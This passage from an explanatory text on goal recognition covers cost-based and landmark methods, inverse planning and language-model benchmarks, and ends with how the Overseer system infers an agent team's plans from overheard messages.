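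In the grid example, horizontal and vertical moves cost 1 and diagonal moves cost $\sqrt{2}$. After six steps, reaching goal A costs about 11.2 with the observed path and 8.1 without it, an excess of about 3.2. For goal C, the excess is about 0.8. With $b = 1$ and equal priors, C is therefore between seven and eight times as probable as A, although the agent has not walked efficiently towards either.

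Ramírez and Geffner's formula is an approximation. The exact likelihood is a sum over all the plans an agent might choose, but the formula in effect keeps only the largest term. If a goal has four equally likely plans and only one includes the observed actions, the agent would produce those actions a quarter of the time, but the formula gives one half. The error is small when one plan is much more likely than the rest.

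To test the method, Ramírez and Geffner generated a plan for a hidden goal, revealed between 10% and 100% of its actions, and checked whether the method ranked that goal among the most probable. In one task, the goal was to spell one of 20 words with blocks. With exact costs, the right word was always among the most probable, but when only 10% of the actions were visible, an average of six words tied for first. Each problem took about 20 minutes. A faster planner that stopped at the first plan it found took less than a minute, but with half the actions visible, it ranked the right word first or equal first in only 54% of problems. It did much better on a hacking task with 15 possible goals, where the right goal was always among the most probable and each problem took under six seconds. Rough costs are risky in this method because the likelihood depends on the difference between two costs,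 and an error of a few actions in either cost can reverse the sign of that difference.

### A cheaper formula for journeys

An observer who follows someone through an airport has to update her estimate every few seconds, and two new planning problems per goal may take too long. Masters and Sardina, in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition for Path-Planning* (2017), replace $c_{\text{without}}$ with $c_{\text{opt}}$, the cost of the cheapest route to the goal of any kind. The cost difference becomes

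$$c_{\text{with}} - c_{\text{opt}}.$$

The observer can compute $c_{\text{opt}}$ once, before the traveller has moved, because it does not depend on the observations.

The two formulas usually agree, because $c_{\text{without}}$ equals $c_{\text{opt}}$ unless every optimal route passes through all the observed locations in order. They differ for goal A in the table, whose optimal plan costs 10, while any plan without the observed actions costs at least 12. The formula that takes less computation gives A a cost difference of 0 and a likelihood of 0.5, which lowers its probability from 98% to 97%.

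The discrepancy can be larger. For example, an agent might walk due north on a grid without diagonal moves, with one goal 10 steps straight ahead and two others 15 steps away, one off to each side. Walking north fits a shortest route to each goal, but the goal ahead has no other shortest route. With $b = 1$, the original formula gives the goal ahead a probability of 47% and the others 27% each. The faster formula gives each a third. Masters and Sardina consider this case unimportant for navigation, and it never arose in their randomly generated problems, which used maps of game landscapes and connected rooms. In their tests with inefficient paths, the original formula took more than four times as long as the faster one at every level of observation.

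The exception should be much more common outside navigation. A grid usually offers many equally short routes, but a person who wants to open a locked cupboard may have to pick up the one key that fits it. Every plan then includes that action, so $c_{\text{without}}$ is infinite. The original formula gives the observation a likelihood of 1, while the one that needs less computation gives it 0.5 and so loses some of the evidence. Masters and Sardina report that the original formula returned no answer in a maze with a single path, where $c_{\text{without}}$ is also infinite. However, they wrote the formula in a form that leads to infinity divided by infinity, and the version above gives 1.

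For journeys, the observer can simplify the calculation further. Let $s$ be the start, $n$ the traveller's last observed location and $g$ a goal. The cost of getting from $s$ to $n$ through the observed locations is the same for every goal, so it has no effect on how the goals rank. What remains is

$$c(n,g) - c(s,g),$$

the distance still to go minus the distance from the start. The goal with the lowest value ranks first. An airport security team could calculate this in advance for every spot in the terminal and watch only the places from which a particular gate is the most probable destination.

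Masters and Sardiña (2019), in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition in Navigational Domains*, show that each goal has a radius within which it is guaranteed to rank first. If distances are the same in both directions, the triangle inequality gives a radius for $g$, compared with a rival $g'$, of

$$\frac{c(g,g') + c(s,g) - c(s,g')}{2}.$$

If the entrance is 100 metres from gate 1 and 80 metres from gate 2, and the gates are 60 metres apart, the radius around gate 1 is 40 metres.

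The formula works without the traveller's route only because it leaves out what the route might reveal. It ranks the possible goals the same way for someone who has walked to gate 2, waited there and come halfway back as for someone who walked directly to the same spot.

### Counting landmarks

The key to the cupboard is an example of a landmark, a fact or action that every successful plan for a given goal must include. Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi (2019), in *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning*, use landmarks to avoid running a planner for each goal. Their simplest score is

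$$\text{score}(G) = \frac{\text{landmarks of } G \text{ achieved so far}}{\text{all known landmarks of } G}.$$

In their example, an agent may be stacking blocks to spell RED, BED or SAD. The observer sees it lift E off A and put E on D. RED then has 6 of its 10 landmarks, BED has 5 of 10 and SAD has 5 of 11, so the scores are 60%, 50% and 45%.

These percentages measure how near each goal is to completion, not how probable it is. A goal that was almost complete before the agent arrived therefore begins with an advantage. Three of RED's six landmarks, for example, come from the starting position, including the fact that nothing is on top of R. The score also does not include priors, and if one goal is a stage on the way to another, the nearer goal scores higher until the agent has gone past it.

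Pereira and colleagues use this score to filter out unlikely goals before running a slower method. Their main recogniser instead averages the scores for each part of the goal, which gives RED 66%, BED 54% and SAD 58%. Another version gives more weight to landmarks that belong to fewer goals. A landmark shared by all three words counts a third as much as one that only RED has. RED ranks first under all three scores.

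Landmarks also help when observations are missing. If an agent has to pass through A, B and C in that order and the observer sees it only at C, she can count A and B as reached too. She can also allow for missed observations by keeping every goal whose score is within, say, 20 percentage points of the highest.

On problems from 15 planning domains, the landmark recognisers never took more than a second. Pereira and colleagues measured up to about 25 seconds for a fast version of Ramírez and Geffner's 2009 method and about 1,200 seconds for the 2010 method. The 1,200-second figure equals the 20-minute limit they set for each problem, so the actual difference may be larger.

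The comparison of accuracy is less clear, because an answer counted as correct if the right goal was anywhere among those returned. A program that returned every candidate would have scored 100%. Widening the margin to 20 points made the landmark recognisers more accurate than almost all the others, though sometimes they also returned more goals. Given 30% or less of the actions, they were no more accurate than the other methods in most domains, and sometimes less accurate, because a short record contains few landmarks.

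### Inverse planning

An observer using the cost formulas compares whole plans, but she can also consider the agent's choices one at a time. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) take this approach in *Action understanding as inverse planning* to explain how people infer goals. They assume that human observers expect agents to plan approximately rationally, given the agents' beliefs about the world.

Let $Q_G(s,a)$ be the value of taking action $a$ in situation $s$ for an agent with goal $G$. In the simplest case, this is minus the cost of taking the action and then continuing to the goal as cheaply as possible. A standard model of an approximately rational agent gives each action the probability

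$$P(a \mid s, G) = \frac{\exp\bigl(b\,Q_G(s,a)\bigr)}{\sum_{a'}\exp\bigl(b\,Q_G(s,a')\bigr)}.$$

The observer multiplies the probabilities of the observed actions to get $P(O \mid G)$ and then applies Bayes' rule. Suppose a woman reaches a fork in a park. The café is 4 minutes away by the left path and 6 by the right, while the library is 5 minutes away by either. With $b = 1$, she goes left with probability 0.88 if she wants the café and 0.5 if she wants the library. If both goals were equally likely beforehand, seeing her go left raises the probability of the café to 64%. Seeing her go left again at a second fork with the same costs would raise it to 76%.

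Baker and colleagues compared this theory with human judgement in three experiments, in which people watched animated agents move through simple mazes and judged their goals. The researchers tested several models with different priors over goals and concluded that people's inferences were approximately rational in this setting. An earlier paper, Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe's *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning*, reports two experiments on judgements made while the agent was still moving and in retrospect.

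When an agent changes direction, the goals an observer infers depend on her prior. If someone walks halfway to one exit and turns back towards another, an observer who assumes a single fixed goal has to treat the first part of the walk as a wasteful mistake. If her prior allows goals to change, she can conclude that he wanted the first exit and then changed his mind.

These experiments test how people infer goals, not whether the same method would find the true goals of real people, whose behaviour is much less tidy than behaviour in an animation.

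Inverse planning also requires a lot of computation up front. Ramírez and Geffner point out that Baker and colleagues' method needs the best value of every action in every situation for every goal, as well as a complete record of the agent's actions. Six blocks on a table can be arranged in 4,051 ways, and ten in about 59 million. Once the observer has these values, processing each new action takes very little computation.

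| Method | Work before the agent acts | Work after each new observation |
|---|---|---|
| Cost with and without the observations | None | Two planning problems per goal |
| Cheaper cost difference | One planning problem per goal | One planning problem per goal |
| Last location only | Distances between the locations of interest | One look-up per goal |
| Landmarks | Finding each goal's landmarks | One count per goal |
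| Inverse planning | The value of every action in every situation, for each goal | One multiplication per goal |

Finding every landmark can be as hard as planning itself, so Pereira and colleagues use an algorithm that finds only some of them. It checks each candidate in a simplified problem where actions never make a fact false. This simplified problem can be solved in polynomial time.

### Agents that are not efficient

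These methods all rely on the agent being roughly efficient, but people get lost, forget things and choose scenic routes. The constant $b$ allows for some inefficiency, but it can produce odd results.

Suppose two goals have equal priors and $b = 1$. The first fits the observations at no extra cost and the second requires an extra cost of 2, so the first has a probability of 81%. If the agent then wanders in a circle and adds 10 to both extra costs, the probability of the first goal rises to 88%, although the agent has only shown that it is not heading efficiently for either. Both likelihoods are now below 1 in 20,000, so neither goal explains the behaviour well, but dividing them by their sum hides this from the observer.

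*Expecting the unexpected* reports that leading goal recognisers give counter-intuitive results even for slightly inefficient agents, though an observer may not notice until the agent is very inefficient. Masters and Sardina (2019), in *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents*, propose a measure of how inefficient the agent is likely to be and a formula that lowers the observer's confidence accordingly. In the example above, an observer who made such a correction by reducing $b$ to 0.1 after watching the agent walk in a circle would give the better goal a probability of only 54%.

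People may not rely on efficiency as much as these methods do. *Towards computational modeling of human goal recognition* describes experiments by Berkovitz (2018) in which, in many cases, people quickly and correctly recognised the goals of very inefficient motions and took longer over efficient ones. This does not necessarily contradict the cost formulas. If two cups stand close together, the most direct reach towards either looks almost the same at first. A hand that swings far out to the left takes a longer path but makes the cup on the right a much less plausible target. An observer who compares costs between goals can use this evidence, while one who keeps only goals with a perfectly efficient plan would rule out both cups.

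Landmark-based recognition depends less on the agent acting efficiently, because an agent opening a locked cupboard needs the key however long it takes. But a wandering agent may also achieve landmarks for goals it does not have. In the main landmark recogniser, a goal's score never falls as more actions come in, so an abandoned goal keeps its score.

The cost formulas work less well for an agent whose plan has already failed. For example, an electric van has enough charge for 100 kilometres, its depot is 90 kilometres away, and there is nowhere to recharge. The driver misses a turning, goes 20 kilometres in the wrong direction, and can no longer reach the depot. This makes $c_{\text{with}}$ infinite and the likelihood zero, so the observer rules out the depot even though the driver is still trying to get there.

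#### Modelling the planning itself

One reply to the objection is to model an agent that is bad at planning. Instead of finding the best plan for each goal, the observer simulates many imaginary agents that plan only a short way ahead:

1. She gives each simulated agent one of the candidate goals and a limited amount of search, which varies at random.
2. The agent searches for a plan until it reaches that limit, follows the best partial plan it has found, and then searches again.
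3. After each real action, she gives more weight to simulated agents whose behaviour matches it.
4. She drops the agents that match poorly and makes copies of those that match well. The share of the total weight behind each goal is its probability.

Statisticians call this procedure sequential Monte Carlo. Some of the simulated drivers heading for the depot will look only a few junctions ahead and miss the same turning as the real driver, so the depot stays among the likely goals even though no successful plan remains. The observer also no longer has to solve every planning problem perfectly to understand an imperfect planner.

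This answers the objection when mistakes come from too little planning. But the simulated agents still choose the most efficient plan they can find, and some human errors have other causes. A smoker who sincerely wants to quit may buy cigarettes every evening. If an observer treats each purchase as an independent slip in planning, the purchases soon look too frequent to be slips. Because his mistakes all suggest that he does not want to quit, each further purchase makes her more confident in that wrong conclusion.

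Allowing for more mistakes also makes the agent's actions weaker evidence of its goals. If the simulated agents plan so poorly that they move almost at random, they behave much the same whatever their goals, and the observer learns little beyond her priors. She needs independent evidence of how well the agent plans, such as its behaviour on an earlier task whose goal she knows. An agent can also plan well from false beliefs about the world, a separate problem that a later section covers.

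### Learning from data instead

An observer could also learn from examples how agents actually behave, including their mistakes. *Goal Recognition as a Deep Learning Task* trains a neural network on sequences of action names. For each fact that could be part of a goal, the network estimates how likely the agent is to want to make it true. The program combines these estimates to choose among the candidate goals. After training, it needs neither a planner nor a model of what each action does.

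Such a recogniser can learn only the mistakes that appear in its training data. A network trained on plans from an efficient planner has no examples of people getting lost. Recordings of real people would include such examples, but someone has to label each recording with the person's goal. Gold's study of beginners also showed that it matters whose behaviour the program learns from.

Reinforcement learning can be used to infer goals without recordings. A program practises reaching each candidate goal in a simulator and learns by trial and error how much each action helps. The observer then compares the real agent's actions with these learned values, much as in inverse planning. Nobody has to write an action model by hand, but the observer must again assume that the agent acts efficiently, because the program learned the values by trying to reach each goal as well as it could.

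## How well do language models recognise goals?

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns from a vast amount of text, much of it about people pursuing goals. It might therefore recognise a goal without a plan library, a planner or recordings of the task. Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models could do this in *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*. "Zero-shot" means the models received no worked examples or extra training.

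### The test

The problems came from an existing benchmark and covered four planning domains:

- In Blocks World, the agent stacks lettered blocks in a particular order. There are about 20 candidate goals, and a full plan has 14 or 15 actions on average.
- Campus has only two candidate goals and plans of about five actions. Gusmão and colleagues included it as a minimum check of competence.
- In Driverlog, drivers and trucks deliver packages. There are about seven candidate goals and 22 actions.
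- In Dock-Worker Robots, robots move containers. There are again about seven candidate goals, but a full plan has about 52 actions.

The recogniser received 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 100% of the agent's actions, in the right order but with random gaps. There were 429 problems at each of the four partial levels and 163 with the whole plan. More than half of all the problems came from Blocks World, so the overall averages depend heavily on it.

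The prompt gave the model the preconditions and effects of every action, the starting situation, the candidate goals and the observed actions. The model had to give each goal a score between 0 and 1, with the scores adding up to one. It then had to list the highest-scoring goal or goals and explain its reasoning.

Two of the models, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, are commercial OpenAI products. The other two, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5-9B, are small enough to run on the researchers' own machine. For comparison, the researchers also ran the landmark method from the previous section, using its simplest score.

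### Accuracy and precision

This table shows how often each recogniser's answer included the true goal:

| Share of actions observed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks | 45% | 59% | 69% | 87% | 99% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67% | 69% | 77% | 86% | 97% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 37% | 45% | 55% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 32% | 36% | 38% | 45% |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3% | 7% | 7% | 21% | 25% |

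GPT-OSS seems to do far better than the landmark method when few actions are visible, but it also returns more goals. As in the earlier landmark tests, an answer counted as correct if the true goal was anywhere in the returned set. With 10% of the actions observed, GPT-OSS returned about five goals on average, while the landmark method returned about one. In one Blocks World problem, GPT-OSS gave all 21 candidates the same score because the observed actions seemed impossible, which counts as a correct answer under this rule.

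Gusmão and colleagues therefore also report precision, which is the credit for a correct answer divided by the number of goals returned. It equals the chance of picking the true goal at random from those returned.

| | Goals returned, 10% observed | Precision, 10% observed | Goals returned, 100% observed | Precision, 100% observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks | 1.3 | 39% | 1.2 | 89% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4.9 | 28% | 1.3 | 94% |
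| GPT-5.4 | 4.6 | 15% | 1.3 | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 16% | 1.8 | 32% |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 0.1 | 3% | 0.3 | 24% |

With few observations, the landmark method is better for an observer who must choose one goal. An observer who can prepare for five possibilities might prefer GPT-OSS, although a wider margin would make the landmark method return more goals too.

When 100% of a plan is observed, the agent has already achieved its goal. The recogniser only has to work out where everything has ended up and check which candidate goals match, which a simple simulation could do. GPT-5.4 still missed the true goal in 21% of these problems, and in 46% of those about dock-worker robots. These are mostly failures to keep track of objects, so they are weak evidence of how well the model would infer the goal of an unfinished plan.

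### What a flat curve shows

GPT-4o was no more accurate with the whole plan than with a tenth of it, whereas a model that uses the evidence should improve as evidence accumulates. Gusmão and colleagues expected this lack of improvement from a model that relies on what is usual in a domain. In terms of Bayes' rule, such a model has a prior but barely updates it. They conclude that GPT-4o relies on its prior expectations and fails to integrate new observations.

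GPT-4o learned more from the actions than its accuracy alone suggests, because it returned fewer goals as it saw more of the plan. In Blocks World, it returned an average of 5.3 goals after seeing 10% of the plan and 2.0 after seeing all of it. Those sets included the true goal 44% and 41% of the time, compared with about 26% and 10% for random sets of the same sizes, so GPT-4o's advantage over chance grew.

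With the dock-worker robots, though, the model did roughly as well as random guessing. Given the whole plan, it returned an average of 1.9 of about seven candidate goals and was right 25% of the time. Any prior it had did not help either.

A flat curve could also come from a model that tries to use every action but loses track of the objects. One way to tell the difference would be to change the plan but keep the same candidate goals. A model that relies on its prior would keep choosing the same goal, while one that loses track would make different mistakes. The order of the candidates also matters. Gusmão and colleagues found that GPT-4o tended to favour the first goal listed, a bias unrelated to the evidence or to what agents usually want.

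### Mistakes in the explanations

The models' explanations contain several kinds of error. In one problem, GPT-4o correctly described an agent putting T on H and A on W, but then gave its full score to a stack of M, O and W, although M and O were not in the observed actions. In another, it wrote that no candidate goal specifically involved block D, when several did.

GPT-5.4 reasoned more carefully but tended to settle on a goal too early. In one problem, it was given a complete four-action plan that spelled CUT by putting U on T and C on U. It recognised that CUT was finished but chose CURT because the agent might be building something larger. The agent would have to take the whole stack apart to get from CUT to CURT, for a total of 14 actions, compared with six if it had aimed at CURT from the start. Under the cost formulas in the previous section, the observed actions would therefore be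 strong evidence against CURT.

GPT-OSS usually worked out the situation after the observed actions and counted how many facts of each goal were already true. This method resembles the landmark score and has the same weakness when one goal is a step towards another.

Some mistakes arose because the prompt did not mention that actions might be missing. If the agent picks up E, puts it down and picks up C, and the record omits the middle action, the agent seems to pick up C while still holding E. Qwen pointed out this kind of contradiction in one problem and refused to continue, while GPT-5.4 generally worked around the gaps. The partial records therefore also tested whether a model would guess that actions were missing. Missing actions can't explain GPT-4o's poor results with the whole plan.

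Qwen often returned nothing. In Driverlog it was right 81% of the time when it saw 70% of the plan but never when it saw the whole plan, so these scores are not a sensible measure of how well it recognises goals. Gusmão and colleagues attribute most of its failures to the output format.

The explanations are weak evidence of why a model chose a goal, because it wrote them after the scores. A model that has already picked the wrong stack may produce a plausible-sounding defence of it. But the contradictions show that the scores and explanations often don't match.

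### Time to reason

Gusmão and colleagues put the scores before the explanation so that the explanation could not influence them. But GPT-OSS produced between about 7,000 and 11,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per problem, compared with about 1,200 for GPT-5.4 and 900 for GPT-4o. Because all three models had to fill in the same form, most of GPT-OSS's output was probably reasoning that came before the scores.

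This may be why a small free model beat OpenAI's best commercial model at the time. GPT-5.4 might have done much better if it had also reasoned at length before answering. But long outputs don't guarantee good answers, since Qwen produced even more text than GPT-OSS.

The researchers ran each test only once and give no error bars, so small differences in the tables may be noise. The gap between GPT-4o's 45% and GPT-OSS's 97% is far too large to be noise. By October 2026, GPT-5.4 was one generation behind OpenAI's newest models and GPT-4o was two behind, so these scores are poor estimates of what the best current models can do.

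### Newer models and disguised names

Replacing every name in the problem with a random string tests whether a model relies on familiar words. The logic of the problem stays the same, but the model can no longer use the meanings of words like "pick up" and "block". Gusmão and colleagues left this test of goal recognition to future work.

For planning, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, tried it on 360 tasks in eight domains:

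| | Tasks solved, normal names | Tasks solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| Best conventional planner | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did almost as well without the names as with them. Its written reasoning showed that it often recognised a familiar puzzle, such as Blocks World, from the structure alone, so it may still have drawn on its training data. But in the four domains it never recognised, it solved only seven fewer tasks without the names.

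These results weaken the view, which Gusmão and colleagues take from earlier work, that language models plan well only by relying on familiar knowledge. They also make it more plausible that a strong current model could recognise goals from the logic of the actions, but they don't show that it can, because finding one plan that works is a different task from comparing how well a partial record of actions fits 20 goals.

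Gusmão and colleagues found that even language models that plan nearly as well as conventional planners did badly at recognition. They had expected recognition to suit language models better than planning, since the model only has to judge actions that somebody else has chosen. However, no model was tested in both studies, and the amount of reasoning differed greatly between them. Corrêa and colleagues report that Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used all 65,536 of its allowed reasoning tokens on one task.

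The choice of plans in a benchmark can also affect the results. *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation* (2026) describes how to reduce a bias in existing test data by generating several different plans for each goal. A leading goal recogniser handled this variety much worse when few actions were visible. A high score on one set of plans may therefore not carry over to an agent that pursues the same goal differently.

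### Naming a goal without a list of candidates

Real observers often have no list of 20 goals to choose from. In *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, Sikes and Sreedharan (2026) asked models to name every fact in a person's goal, given part of the goal and the person's full plan. The person had based the plan on false beliefs about the starting situation, and the model saw both the true situation and the one the person believed in. An answer was correct only if it included every fact in the goal and nothing else.

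Qwen3.5-27B, a larger relative of the Qwen model above, did best. It was completely right in 52% of the planetary rover problems it finished, but in only 12% of the satellite problems it finished. Rewording the prompt slightly cut the satellite figure to 1%. Many of the wrong answers were partly right. With the better prompt, the model found 55% of the facts the researchers had hidden in the satellite problems.

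Sikes and Sreedharan then let the models question another language model that knew the goal. This raised the share of correct answers from 13% to 42% for Google's Gemma-4-26B in Blocks World, but lowered it from 52% to 37% for Qwen in the rover problems. The replies often listed the facts of the goal, although some contained mistakes. After reading them, Qwen included facts that were not part of the goal in 34% of its rover answers, up from 5%. Extra information can therefore make a model's answer worse even when much of it is correct.

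### Everyday goals

Language models should recognise goals better in everyday tasks, because knowing what people usually want is more useful when watching someone cook than when watching someone stack lettered blocks. *Benchmarking Egocentric Multimodal Goal Inference for Assistive Wearable Agents* (2025) introduced a test with 3,477 scripted examples recorded from the wearer's point of view. The paper reports that people choosing the wearer's goal from several options were right 93% of the time, while the best model that could interpret both images and text reached about 84%. Choosing from a list is easier than describing the goal unaided, and the researchers considered the models still far from practical use.

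What people do on their phones and computers is another everyday source of evidence about their goals. In *Identifying User Goals From UI Trajectories*, Berkovitch, Efros and colleagues (2024) took recordings made to train programs to carry out instructions and reversed the task, so that a model saw the actions and had to work out the instruction. They scored the model's description by whether it meant the same as the original instruction.

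Even a perfect observer could fail a test of goal recognition. *Small Models, Big Results* (2025) gives the example of a user who may have chosen a flight for its price or its departure time. If the cheapest flight also leaves at the most convenient hour, an observer cannot tell from the choice which reason the user had.

How well a language model recognises a goal may also depend on how far ahead the goal lies. *Learning Long Short-Term Intention within Human Daily Behaviors* (2025) compared ChatGPT with a specialised method for household robots and found that ChatGPT inferred short-term intentions well but tended to overlook long-term ones. The comparison was informal, so it is only weak evidence.

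### Leaving the updating to Bayes' rule

If language models know what people usually do but combine observations badly, another program could combine the observations for them. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) joins language models to the inverse planning described in the previous section. In such a system, the language model can estimate how probable each action would be under each goal, and the other program can use Bayes' rule to update the probability of each goal.

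Suppose the model judges each of five actions to be twice as likely when the neighbour wants pasta as when he wants eggs. Multiplying the five ratios gives odds of 32 to 1 for pasta, even if the model would have been poor at weighing all five actions together. But if he wants eggs and the model makes the same mistake about every action, the observer will be just as confident in the wrong goal.

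## How can an agent's progress be inferred from a few overheard messages?

The methods described so far start from a record of actions. When the observed agents are programs running on machines hundreds of miles apart, a remote observer sees almost none of their actions and has to rely on the messages they send one another. *Monitoring Teams by Overhearing* (Kaminka, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes Overseer, a program that infers from these messages which plan each team member is carrying out. A message is often easy to interpret because it names a plan, but it is hard to work out what an agent is doing during the long gaps between messages.

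### A simulated evacuation

Kaminka and colleagues tested Overseer on a team of 11 to 20 programs that simulated the evacuation of civilians from a threatened area. A human commander marked where the civilians were stranded and where they would be safe. One program planned routes, another looked up enemy threats, and simulated helicopters collected the civilians. Four research groups had built these programs separately, without this task in mind. To turn them into a team, the researchers gave each one a proxy, a second program that coordinated with the other proxies on its behalf.

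The proxies shared a plan hierarchy of about 40 team plans, each carried out jointly by all members of a team or subteam. The top plan, "evacuate", begins with "process orders" and later includes "execute mission", in which the helicopters fly to the landing zone and carry out "landing-zone manoeuvres". At that point the transport helicopters and their escorts follow separate plans. Some plans recur during a mission, so a single agent may go through hundreds of steps in one run.

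The people running the evacuation needed to know whether it was on course. During trial runs, operators in different parts of the country sometimes had to phone one another urgently to check that the system was still working. Putting all the computers in one room did not solve the problem, because each program displayed its output differently. Overseer lets an operator ask what the team, a subteam or a single agent is doing now, what it will probably do next, and how likely it is to fail.

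Each overheard message names its sender, the team that should receive it, and a plan to start or end. In a message from September 1999, the program that took the commander's input instructed the whole team to end a plan called "determine-number-of-helos". In another, logged less than three minutes later, an agent instructed one group of escorts to commit to "prepare-to-execute-mission".

### When team members send messages

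The proxies followed a set of rules called STEAM to decide when to send messages. Tambe presented STEAM in *Towards Flexible Teamwork* (1997). He had earlier worked on simulated attack helicopters whose coordination was programmed case by case, and the helicopters kept failing in unexpected ways. In one exercise, the commander finished fighting and flew home, leaving the rest of the company at the battle position. In another, one pilot processed its orders before the others and set off without them.

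STEAM prevents such failures by requiring team members to agree on when a team plan starts and ends. To start one:

1. The team leader broadcasts its commitment to the plan.
2. The other members broadcast their own commitments in turn.
3. Once every member has done so, the team begins.

After that, no member may simply drop the plan. If an agent discovers that the plan has succeeded, become impossible or become irrelevant, it must make sure its teammates know. In Tambe's example, a pilot sees an enemy tank on the route, broadcasts the tank's position, and tells the team to end "fly-flight-plan" and evade the tank.

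A team that followed these rules to the letter would send a great many messages. STEAM therefore compares the cost of a message with the expected cost of staying silent. Let $c$ be the cost of sending the message, $q$ the probability that the teammates do not already know what it says, and $L$ the loss to the team if they act without knowing it. The agent sends the message only if

$$qL > c.$$

Pilots flying in clear weather don't announce that they have reached a waypoint, because everyone can see it and missing it does little harm. They do announce a tank, even though their teammates have probably seen it too ($q$ is low), because $L$ is very high.

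The same test applies to starting a plan, with $q$ now the probability that the teammates are not yet committed to it and $L$ the loss from starting without them. If the members have just finished a plan together and only one plan can follow, $q$ is low and they can start without a message. If several plans would work equally well, or some members did not take part in the previous plan, $q$ is high. STEAM used only rough values for these quantities, such as "low" and "high".

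Tambe compared agents that applied this test with agents that always sent a message. The latter exchanged at least 10 to 20 times as many messages on the same missions, and the attack simulation could no longer run in real time with more than six of them. They also sent more messages in mission phases with more teamwork, with a correlation of 0.80. The correlation was −0.34 for the selective agents because they kept quiet while their teamwork was going smoothly, so an observer can't assume that a silent team is idle.

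In *Monitoring Deployed Agent Teams* (2001), Kaminka, Pynadath and Tambe report that agents rarely announced both the start and the end of the same plan. The message that ended a plan usually came only from the first team member to find a reason to end it.

### Why the agents did not report to the observer

A more obvious way to follow the team would be to have every agent report its state. Kaminka and colleagues estimated how many messages this would take for 11 agents during a 15-minute run:

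| What the agents send | Messages per run |
|---|---|
| Regular reports of their state | About 50,000 |
| A report whenever a plan starts or ends | About 2,000 |
| Only their routine messages to one another | About 100 |

With regular reports, each agent would send about five messages per second, and the total would nearly double for a team of 20. The observer would also have to process every message. Reporting only changes would require far fewer messages. Two thousand short messages in 15 minutes is only about two per second, so network capacity alone is a weak argument against reporting only changes.

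The better argument against having agents report their progress is that somebody would have to modify them. They were already running in several universities and government laboratories, and changes could disrupt their carefully timed tasks. An operator who later wanted different information would have to change the agents again. Overseer needs no such changes, and it can still estimate an agent's state when a message gets lost. However, Kaminka and colleagues note that a few well-chosen messages sent for the observer's benefit can make monitoring easier.

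Because Overseer relies on routine messages, it receives only about one message for every 20 changes of state. Some agents send just one or two in an entire run. But Overseer has a better plan library than most observers, because the operator who installs it has usually also written the team's plans. The library only has to contain the names of the main steps and the order in which they can occur, not a description of how each program does its work.

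### The state of one agent

Overseer's basic method follows each agent separately and updates its estimate at every tick of a clock. For each plan $X$ in the hierarchy, it keeps two probabilities:

- $E_t(X)$ is the probability that the agent is executing $X$ at tick $t$.
- $W_t(X)$ is the probability that the agent has finished $X$ but is waiting, and has not begun the next plan. It may still be sending a message, for example.

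An agent executes several plans at once because plans contain smaller plans. A pilot flying to the landing zone is also executing "evacuate", so both plans can have a probability of 1.

To update these probabilities, the observer needs three more quantities:

- $d_X$ is the average duration of $X$ in ticks.
- $p_{XY}$, the transition probability, is the chance that the agent goes on to $Y$ when it finishes $X$.
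- $m_{XY}$, the message probability, is the chance that the agent sends a message when it goes from $X$ to $Y$.

The designers can estimate all three from records of earlier runs, and can also ask experts how long plans last. But the message probability holds only under conditions similar to those of the earlier runs. When Tambe simulated poor visibility, his pilots began to announce their waypoints, as the test $qL > c$ implies. An observer that had learned $m_{XY}$ in clear weather would not expect these messages and would infer too little from their absence.

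For the duration of a plan with no smaller plans inside it, Overseer uses an exponential distribution. The probability that such a plan ends within $n$ ticks of starting is

$$1 - e^{-n/d_X}.$$

This distribution is memoryless. A plan that has already run for 50 ticks is exactly as likely to end at the next tick as one that has just started, so the observer doesn't have to record when each plan began. A plan that contains other plans ends when the last of them ends.

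Few real plans behave like this. If a flight always took close to 60 ticks, the formula would still give a 39% chance that it was over after 30. In the evacuation, flights lasted from 15 seconds to almost two minutes, depending on the route. The route planner normally answered within seconds, but when it crashed, the other agents waited a long time before giving up on it. A model that accounted for the route or the stage of the mission could predict durations better. Kaminka and colleagues decided against one because tracking the agent's history would make every update slower.

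### Updating when no message arrives

At most ticks, the observer hears nothing from a given agent. It first calculates the probability that the agent has just finished $X$:

$$F_t(X) = E_t(X)\,\bigl(1 - e^{-1/d_X}\bigr).$$

It subtracts $F_t(X)$ from the probability of executing $X$ and divides it between two destinations:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{executing the next plan } Y &: \quad F_t(X)\,p_{XY}\,(1 - m_{XY})\\
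\text{waiting after } X &: \quad F_t(X)\sum_{Y} p_{XY}\,m_{XY}
\end{aligned}$$

The observer assigns the next plan the probability that the agent would move on without sending a message. The remaining probability goes to the agent waiting, because in those cases it would send a message before moving on, and the observer hasn't heard one. The derivation in Kaminka and colleagues' paper is a safer basis for code than the printed pseudocode, where one line leaves out a multiplication and can produce negative probabilities.

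Suppose a plan lasts 60 ticks on average, only one plan can follow it, and the agent announces the change with probability 0.9. The observer hears the plan start and then hears nothing for 60 ticks.

1. The probability that the plan is still running is $e^{-60/60}$, or about 0.37.
2. The probability that it has ended is the remaining 0.63.
3. Nine tenths of that, or 0.57, goes to "finished but waiting".
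4. The other tenth, 0.06, goes to the next plan. Some of this would in turn move on to later plans, but the example ignores them.

The most likely state is therefore that the agent has finished and is waiting. An operator who only wants to know whether the agent has started the next plan can be more certain, because there is a 94% chance that it has not.

#### What a missing message means

The high probability assigned to waiting depends on Overseer's assumption that an overdue message is still to come. Once probability has moved into the waiting state, only a message can move it out, however long the silence lasts.

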